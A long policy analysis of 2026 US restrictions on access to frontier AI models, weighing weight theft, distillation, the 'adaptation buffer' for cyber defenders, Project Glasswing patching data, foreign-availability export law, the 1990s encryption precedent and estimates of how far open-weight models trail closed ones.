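Supporters of denial offer little assurance that this condition holds. Mahmood told Congress that current protections for weights are "likely insufficient", even though Anthropic's security chief had said he spent almost half his working time protecting them. Mahmood names hackers and insiders as the dangers. A Chinese group has tried to get into OpenAI by sending its staff deceptive emails. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than two thousand pages of documents to benefit China's AI programme.

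Ding's documents described technology such as Google's AI data centres. His case shows that an insider can get valuable secrets out, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier model. Mahmood's evidence for model theft is second-hand. It comes from interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which insiders said they believed that foreign states regularly steal model weights. This does not fit well with his claim that Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months, because Chinese companies should have been closer if they had regularly received the best American weights. But an intelligence service could use stolen weights in secret, and public benchmarks would not reveal it.

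Security could be improved, but some measures would weaken American AI research. Congress has told the Department of War to draw up security standards for AI, but Mahmood notes that the law sets no deadline for implementing them and covers only direct military contractors. He also worries about foreign staff, citing an estimate that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, whose law requires citizens to help its intelligence services. The estimate covers where researchers studied and doesn't measure how many of them spy. Excluding all of those who studied in China would remove many of the people who produce the American lead.

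### Keeping barred users off hosted services

The government can order a developer to refuse certain customers, but the developer still has to recognise them. Kratsios wrote in an April memo that copying campaigns, mostly based in China, were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection (ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it found, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could produce as many, so investigators have to notice that many ordinary-looking accounts are working together.

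Hackers may be harder to catch than people trying to copy a model, because planning one break-in takes far fewer answers from it. Anthropic began keeping all data sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to help it investigate such attacks. But Lawfare reports that favourable test results came with a concession that it is "likely impossible" to rule out every general method of defeating a model's safeguards.

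Mythos was limited to a short list of approved users, which should be much easier to police. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the China-linked group had still gained access to it before the June order, though Semafor could not establish how. If the report is right, vetting customers did not keep the model from the users officials most wanted to exclude.

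Supporters respond with plans to improve detection and punish offenders. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of organisations that extract capabilities from American models and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Sanctions might deter a company that wants foreign customers and investors, but a spy agency or criminal gang has much less to lose from them.

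### Uranium and software

Weapons controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to produce and impossible to copy. A state that gives some away has less left, and the recipient has to enrich or buy more to build a second bomb. Model weights are a file, so whoever steals or downloads them can make a thousand copies at almost no cost. Moolenaar and his fellow chairman make the same point about Chinese models, which anyone can download once, adapt, rename and build into other products.

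Supporters of restriction usually reply that making a frontier model is hard, even if copying one is easy. Training one takes scarce chips, a great deal of money and skilled researchers, and Anthropic argues that China doesn't have enough chips or money. It also argues that better methods won't remove the need for chips, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to those methods.

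This reply gives a good reason to expect few independent makers of frontier models, and so few places to guard. But having few makers offers no protection once a copy has been stolen or leaked, or once one of them decides to publish its model. Chips still limit how many copies a thief can run at once, which matters to an army that wants thousands of AI agents but much less to a gang attacking one hospital. A state that steals weights also has reasons to keep them to itself, so a theft would not necessarily make the model available to everyone.

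The comparison with nuclear weapons also overlooks that defenders use these models to repair software, so restricting access can hinder them. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, given access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order shut out cyber defenders in partner countries along with everyone else. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from fixing the weak systems they attack.

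### What would count against the view

Supporters can explain almost any result by crediting the controls when Chinese models trail and blaming loopholes when they keep close. Anthropic does both. It calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for how close Chinese laboratories have stayed. Both claims could be true, but together they imply that closing the loopholes should widen the gap, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

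A test of this view began in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted remote use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind under chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. That would be a move towards the gap Anthropic predicts, but still short of the 12 months at the bottom of its range. If officials enforce the new rules well and the gap is still only a few months at the end of 2027, the case that restrictions can keep capabilities from rivals for long will be very weak.

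An open-weight model that matches a withheld one at the skill that worried the government, as Zhipu's appears to, is more direct evidence against the view than one that catches up on general benchmarks, because overall scores don't show differences between skills. CEPA, another think tank, predicted that Chinese systems would probably match Fable 5 within months, and Raschka's estimate of the gap in December suggests that one already had, at least in overall capability.

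A confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state would show that restriction had failed to keep the model from that state. It would do less damage to the narrower aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals and never expected to keep them from a superpower. That aim would fail if terrorists or criminals could easily download a model with those capabilities and strip out its safeguards. The House chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing time.

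## The view that restriction buys time to prepare

Some people who favour restriction expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. They still want to slow the spread to give defenders time to repair software, train staff or stockpile medical supplies. On this view, a restriction that fails after six months may still have served its purpose if defenders finished preparing first.

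### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued for this view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a response to Hendrycks and colleagues. She shares their fear of AI-assisted terrorism and agrees that society cannot yet reliably prevent such attacks, but thinks they have chosen the wrong goal.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Training the best model costs more each year, so few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But a model that can help a novice hack a power grid stays dangerous after better models exist, and the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

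She adapts the usual comparison with uranium by imagining that a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects permanent nonproliferation of AI to become more invasive and less effective in the same way.

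Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when attackers can easily get it. Governments can lengthen it by delaying the capability's spread with limited restrictions, or by spotting the danger earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

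Among other things, she suggests using the time to train infrastructure operators, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch. Many of these measures do not require a frontier model, so people without access to one could use the time too.

Toner acknowledges that this may not work, because the buffer may be too short or a new technique may suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The official who wanted Anthropic's model locked down only until the government had hardened its own security made a similar argument.

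### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the buffer exists and why it ends. In their model, a developer's spending on computing power determines how well its AI performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead, which the paper calls the performance effect.

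The paper cites estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that every nine months better methods halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million after 13 months and $1 million after a little over three and a half years. A leader that kept spending $100 million would have, after 13 months, a model that would originally have cost $400 million. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the pattern would be the same.

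Large developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities before smaller ones reach them. Pilz and colleagues call this interval a "critical period", when defenders can use the leader's model to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models do. This head start helps less if better models stop being more useful for a task, because the followers then catch up. It may also fail to protect people where attack is much easier than defence. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design.

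The basic model assumes that people can use only the AI they train themselves. The paper later drops this assumption, because a developer that publishes an AI's weights gives the capability immediately to people who could not have afforded the training. The critical period can then end long before training becomes cheap.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a period in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said at the launch that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

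Project Glasswing's launch partners were twelve large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Smaller participants brought the first group to about 50. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the company had merged the project with another programme for security professionals and set up three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

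The partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Firefox's developers fixed 271 in a single version, over ten times as many as they had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic has not published the total number of flaws the partners have fixed.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has a fuller public record. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November shows how few of the results had led to a repair:

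| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Known to have a released fix | 629 |

Maintainers had thus fixed about 12 per cent of what Anthropic reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher and reports only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. The ledger includes a flaw's details only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the difference from 629. The ledger also grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in those two months, so maintainers had probably had little time to deal with many of the reports.

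Businesses using Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, did better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses fixing their own code. For them, having staff who could change the software mattered more than having the best model.

### How much time is left

The time that a defender has to spare is the lag minus the time the work takes:

usable time = lag − (finding + repairing + installing)

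AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, or about 122 to 213 days, and describes it as a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. The credit-rating company Moody's found that users then take a median of 107 days to install the patch for flaws with no known attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). At those rates, if a developer finds a flaw 30 days after getting access to a model, users would install the patch about 151 days after the developer got access.

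The table compares this case with two others. In one, the owner of an online service is assumed to install the fix within a week. In the other, the repair takes the full 90 days that developers conventionally get before a flaw becomes public.

| Software | Days to find, repair and install | Left after a 4-month lag | Left after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | 30 + 14 + 7 = 51 | 71 | 162 |
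| Ordinary installed software | 30 + 14 + 107 = 151 | −29 | 62 |
| Installed software, slow repair | 30 + 90 + 107 = 227 | −105 | −14 |

In both cases, restriction buys enough time to repair online services, but not software that is repaired slowly. Ordinary installed software needs a lag of about five months. AISI warned that its results did not predict when downloadable models would match Mythos Preview. But Zhipu's model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attack tools after about five months, which would leave almost no spare time to repair ordinary software.

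Even a positive result does not make everyone safe, because half of installations take longer than the median. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to work out what it fixes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI releases, says that this now takes them hours instead of days or weeks. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers data from the security company Rapid7, also suggests that attackers move quickly. Users who wait 107 days to install a patch may therefore be in danger long before attackers have a model comparable to Mythos. However, attackers use only a small share of flaws. VulnCheck found attacks on two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic.

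The lag between models is also only a rough guide to when a particular attacker will be ready. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of open-weight releases, distinguishes this lag from the time an actor needs to find a substitute. A spy with a stolen login faces no delay, while a small gang may need weeks to get a downloaded model working.

Most of the lag would exist without a government order, because Anthropic keeps its weights private and other developers need time to catch up. But a hosted model with weak safeguards can end the lag early. Fable 5 went on public sale 63 days after Glasswing began. If attackers could bypass its safeguards from the start, users had 19 days to install fixes after the 44 days spent finding and repairing flaws. The June order could have added 18 days at most, and it also cut defenders off from the new models until the trusted-partner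 exemption two weeks later, so it probably gave them very little usable time.

### Shutting out foreign defenders

If a government lets only its own nationals use a model, a foreign developer has to wait for a downloadable equivalent, which attackers get on the same day. She still needs 151 days to find and repair flaws and install the fixes, so she finishes 151 days after attackers get the equivalent, whether the lag was four months or seven. A domestic developer finishes 29 days late with the four-month lag but 62 days early with the seven-month lag. If the government admits the foreign developer after 60 days, she finishes 89 days late with the shorter lag and two days early with the longer one.

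The loss is smaller for foreigners who use American software, because they can install American fixes as soon as anyone else. An American company could also scan foreign code and send its findings to the developers, who would still have to write the fixes without the model. The loss would be greatest for software written and used only abroad.

The restricting country would also suffer, because its own companies run foreign code. For example, the lead developer of curl, a tool that programs around the world use to transfer data, is Swedish. The June order barred foreign nationals ten days after Anthropic announced its expansion to more than 15 countries. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that anyone who says a restriction buys time should first name the groups it affects and list each group's substitutes.

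### Wasted and unequally shared time

Critics object that defenders often waste the time, and that those who need it most get the least of it. Ee and Kraprayoon (*Beyond Glasswing*, 2026) support early access for defenders but share this worry. They compare the problem to China's experience with Covid-19. China kept the virus largely under control for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than Western ones and too few old people took them. As a result, many people died when the restrictions ended.

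Hospitals, ports and utilities often lack the staff to use a frontier model even if they have access. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing group consisted largely of big American firms. The June expansion added more operators of essential services, but only about 200 organisations then had access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

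Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. In October the company said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's lead developer had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, while 19 described no vulnerability and used up some of the time that restriction gives maintainers to fix real flaws.

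It is unclear whether the government has used the time better. In July, the White House announced a clearinghouse to check flaws found by AI and pass them to the people who can fix them. But the Stimson Center points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

Supporters of the buffer can reply that slow defenders need more help, and that giving attackers the capability sooner would make things worse. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders matter most, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. One federal programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. Some protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, do not depend on a particular patch. The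 Stimson Center, which opposes lasting restrictions, concedes that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos.

The reply is a convincing defence of short restrictions, but it also implies that much of the benefit depends on other spending. Cutting the median installation time from 107 days to 47 would help ordinary software as much as adding two months to the lag. It would also help foreign users and keep helping after the capability had spread.

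## The view that restriction fails because equivalents exist elsewhere

Many critics of the June order accepted that frontier models can be dangerous. They objected that the American government has power only over American suppliers, so users who lose access to one model can move to another, often a Chinese one. On this view, when one country restricts a capability alone, the same people still get it from a different supplier, and the restricting country loses customers, strains its alliances and gives up some of its influence over how people use AI.

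Critics have less to prove than supporters of restriction, who must show that every route to the capability is closed. To show that restriction fails for a given group of outsiders, critics need to identify only one supplier whose model can do the work and that the restricting government cannot shut down.

### The critics of the June order

Two days after the shutdown, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. It had more than 100 signatories by the following day, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*. The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said the models are "not uniquely good" at this.

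As the signatories understood it, the research behind the order had tested whether Fable 5 could tell that a particular piece of code was insecure. A model needs that ability to write secure code. The signatories said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce the results.

Only the availability of Kimi 2.7 fully supports the critics' view, because Lutnick could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. He could have sent OpenAI a similar letter or extended the order to Opus and Sonnet, so the availability of those models shows only that the order was too narrow.

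The signatories gave no test results, and their comparison covers one kind of task, so it does not show that Kimi 2.7 could match Fable 5 at planning and carrying out a whole attack. They also thought the Chinese government probably had private models better than the published ones. If so, the order would have denied Chinese intelligence less than officials hoped, but criminals would not have gained access to those models.

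Critics say that the order fails to stop attackers because equivalents to Fable 5 are easy to find, and that it harms defenders by taking the model away. These complaints are in some tension, because defenders could switch to the same equivalents, and attackers would also lose anything defenders cannot replace. Both can be right only if the two groups have different substitutes.

Restrictions burden defenders more than attackers to some extent. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." A hospital may require its security team to get approval for each new tool and may forbid Chinese models, whereas an attacker can download whatever works. But many of the letter's signatories said they already used other models every day for security work. For them, losing Fable 5 was probably more of an inconvenience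 than a serious loss of capability.

Other critics were more worried about business. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought the restrictions were badly timed because China was catching up. The analyst Christopher Wood stressed that GLM-5.2 offered companies comparable benefits at a much lower cost. That price difference is also a reason not to attribute every lost customer to the order, since some companies would have switched anyway to save money.

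### What the restricting country can lose

A short shutdown can keep affecting customers' decisions after it ends. Take a hypothetical foreign firm for which an American model is worth $100,000 a year more than the best Chinese alternative, but a sudden shutdown would cost $600,000. The firm should stay with the American model only if it thinks the yearly chance of a shutdown is below one in six. If an 18-day order raised its estimate from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, it would have reason to leave, even if the American model were still better.

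The firm might instead keep both models available, which would cost less than leaving but still reduce its dependence on the American supplier. That dependence gives Washington influence, because it can pressure an American developer but has no similar leverage over a model that a foreign firm runs on its own machines. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

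A government can reduce these drawbacks by exempting allies and publishing the conditions under which it would cut off access. The June order did neither, so the criticism applies to it more strongly than to restrictions in general.

### Foreign availability in American law

American export law has long recognised the argument that controls fail when equivalents exist elsewhere, under the name "foreign availability". According to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls, which Congress included when it rewrote the law in 2018, unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective", and officials should use them only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. This gives the government considerable discretion, because Lutnick could say that keeping Fable 5 from foreign military intelligence was such an interest.

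Part 768 of the export regulations, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out how to test this argument. A company that thinks a controlled item is available abroad can submit evidence, such as a foreign manufacturer's catalogue. BIS studies it, and the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide whether the item passes four tests. The last column of the table applies those tests to the Chinese open-weight models of June 2026.

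| Test | What the company has to show | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country | Yes |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | Yes, for models that Chinese companies publish |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item abroad to make the control ineffective | Copies are unlimited, but the chips to run them are not |
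| Comparable quality | The foreign item is similar in function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the control's purpose | Disputed |

The quality test is a sensible way to define "comparable" because it depends on the purpose of the control. Officials were worried about hacking, so GLM-5.2's ability to find and exploit security flaws would matter more than its lower score on a general index.

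If the item passes all four tests, the Secretary has to lift the control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign availability. For AI, that would have meant asking Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing their models.

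The procedure would probably not have helped Anthropic. It compares a foreign item with the characteristics in the controlled item's entry on the Commerce Control List, and Fable 5 had no entry. Four months is also more than six times as long as the order lasted. It is roughly the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026, so an equivalent could have appeared around the time the Secretary was deciding whether one existed.

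Part 768 is also a relic of the Cold War. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been American allies in NATO since 2004. The regulation rests on a 1979 act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. BIS still published the procedure in June 2026, but it is more useful as a checklist for judging a restriction than for getting one lifted.

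Section 4817, one of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited, is newer and raises similar questions. According to FindLaw's text, officials who identify an "emerging" technology must consider its development abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread. Officials must also give the public a chance to comment.

The section lets the Secretary impose an interim control by telling one company that it needs a licence, but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires officials to consider those factors. There was no interagency review before the order, so Lutnick appears to have used the power without the required inquiry, unless officials had identified frontier models as an emerging technology earlier. Officials could still have imposed the order if they had held the inquiry, because the law requires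 them only to consider the factors.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration built a version of the argument into its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new control, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it applied to a model's weights only if all of these were true:

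- The developer had not made the weights widely available.
- Training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations.
- The model was at least as powerful as the most advanced open-weight models.

Open-weight models needed no licence, however powerful they were. A closed model that became less powerful than the best open-weight model no longer needed one either, even if its training had exceeded the threshold. Each better open-weight release automatically raised the level at which the control began, without officials having to hold a hearing or wait for a company to complain.

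If the rule had survived, and assuming that Fable 5's training exceeded the threshold, its weights would have needed a licence in June, when it was well ahead of the best open-weight model. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had apparently overtaken it, so the requirement would probably have lapsed. Using Fable 5 over the internet would not have needed a licence at either date, because the new control covered weights.

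The rule applied the same way whether the best open-weight model was foreign or American, so an American company could have weakened the controls on its competitors by publishing a strong model of its own. This was consistent with the rest of export law, which, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, generally excludes software already in wide circulation.

Officials also tried to control some foreign substitutes by applying the rule to certain weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using American technology or equipment. In principle, that could cover a closed Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips. But the developer could escape the control by publishing the weights, which would spread the capability much further.

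The rule gave allies much better terms than they had in June 2026. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule was stricter on chips, and limited the number that many other countries could buy.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with "dozens of countries" that the rule treated as second-tier. Critics also pointed to these harms, but the department did not say that foreign equivalents would have made the rule ineffective.

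Kessler told his staff not to enforce it and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". A year later, he defended an order that blocked access to Fable 5 for everyone, including those countries.

The department announced the change in a press release and said a formal regulation would follow. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes the rescission as "planned" and says companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule.

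### The encryption precedent

Critics of export controls on software often point to encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A longer key gives an eavesdropper more values to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. No computer can try every value of a 128-bit key.

For much of the 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. Netscape offered its popular web browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to most foreigners. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare time on institutional computers to break a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in about eight days.

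President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. He also determined that exporting it could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, which ruled out in advance the critics' main argument that equivalents existed elsewhere. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations still exempts these items from mandatory foreign-availability review. The government later allowed exports of 56-bit encryption, at first only by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys.

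In June 1999, Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues published a survey of foreign alternatives to American encryption products. They counted 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption methods such as Triple DES. They also found 512 foreign companies, in at least 67 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

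The number of strong products, about a fifth of the 805 counted, is better evidence than the total because a foreign product with weak encryption was no substitute for a strong American one. One author worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption and stood to gain from looser rules. The survey counted products and companies, not users, so it showed that people could get strong encryption but not how many did.

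In January 2000, the US government let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length after a one-time technical review, except to seven countries it accused of sponsoring terrorism. Foreign competition was one of several pressures behind the change. Online shopping also needed strong encryption, American software companies had lobbied hard, and a federal appeals panel had ruled in 1999 that the controls violated the free speech of a mathematician who wanted to publish his code.

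The controls probably had an effect while they lasted. Most people use the settings that come with their software, so the 40-bit browser must have left a lot of foreign traffic easier to read, even though stronger products were on sale. But the weak encryption outlived the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which put Americans at risk too.

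### How far the precedent applies to AI

Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP, an email encryption program, largely by himself in 1991. The mathematics was public, and he needed only an ordinary computer. Few companies can afford the very large training run a frontier model needs. This difference is why Hoffman and colleagues found hundreds of foreign suppliers of encryption, while the strongest downloadable AI models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese.

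Access is less secure when it depends on a few suppliers. If three companies each had an even chance of stopping publication and decided independently, the chance that all three would stop is one in eight. If one government decided for all three, with the same even chance, it would be one in two. No government could have persuaded 67 countries to restrict encryption, but the Chinese government could cut off most of the supply of strong open-weight models by itself.

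Encryption also reaches a point where it is good enough. Once nobody can break a message, a stronger method adds little, so a foreign product can permanently replace an American one. But AI models keep improving, and an outsider whose model matched the frontier in June may be well behind by December. The encryption precedent applies best to tasks with a fixed threshold, such as finding a common kind of software flaw. Even then, an attacker may need a better model if defenders use newer ones to fix the easy flaws first.

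Substitute AI models are also harder to run than encryption software was. Any home computer in the 1990s could encrypt an email, but the largest open-weight models need expensive chips. A downloaded model could therefore be an adequate substitute for a criminal gang but not for an army that needs to run thousands of copies.

Despite these differences, one company willing to publish its model can supply everyone, however much the training cost. The argument from equivalents is therefore sound for capabilities that someone abroad has already published, but much weaker as a prediction that someone will always publish new ones.

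### What would count against the view

The claim that equivalents exist elsewhere is almost impossible to refute if critics choose the comparison afterwards, because some open-weight model will nearly always match a restricted one at something. A fair test would require them to name the task and the users in advance. If the United States restricted a model because of one dangerous skill, and a year later nobody outside its reach had published or sold a model with that skill, the restriction would have limited access to the skill and not just changed who supplied it.

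Attackers' behaviour would be more direct evidence than benchmark results. If the view is right, a hacking group whose accounts are closed by one developer should switch to another model and do about as much damage. If investigators regularly found that such groups gave up or became much less successful, the substitutes would not have been good enough for them, even if they had scored as well on benchmarks.

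Evidence that the equivalents depend on American models would also count against the view. Chinese developers may owe some of their progress to distilling those models. If their releases fell further behind after American companies cut off their access, the restriction would have weakened the substitutes as well as limiting access to the American models.

The claims about commercial cost need separate evidence. If foreign customers returned to Anthropic soon after 30 June and did not start keeping a Chinese model in reserve, the order did less commercial damage than critics feared, but that would not show that the order kept any capability from an attacker.

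## How far downloadable models trail the frontier overall

In 2026, estimates of how far the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones ranged from about two months to about eight, even for the same model. yaroslavvb put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, put it about eight months behind. This disagreement matters most for restrictions meant to delay access to comparable capabilities.

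### From test scores to months

To measure a lag, a tester puts all the models on one scale of ability and then finds the date when a closed model first reached the open model's position on it. CAISI takes its scale from the theory of school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the record of which models solved which tasks. The formula is:

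chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, so it is the same for easy and hard tasks. CAISI sets the scale so that a 200-point lead triples the odds of success.

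In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio somewhere between about 10 and 16. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
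|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A test made up of tasks that V4 Pro nearly always solves will therefore hardly show the gap.

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If the two models performed equally well, OpenAI's models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, enough to raise the odds of solving a task by about a third every month.

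The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, according to Raschka. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. If a new leading open-weight model came out every 120 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 to 184 days between releases and average 124. Estimates made on release day are therefore lower than averages over time.

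People willing to use a Chinese company's service could use Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly sooner than those who wanted to download it. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

All these figures measure past lags. A lag of 93 days doesn't mean that someone shut out of today's best closed model will have an equivalent in 93 days. A government considering a restriction needs to know how long that wait will be, but nobody can measure it until an equivalent is available.

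### The main estimates

Epoch AI measures the lag using the ECI, its combined score for model capability. In October 2025, it found that downloadable models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three in its headline. The 90 per cent confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months for the year so far.

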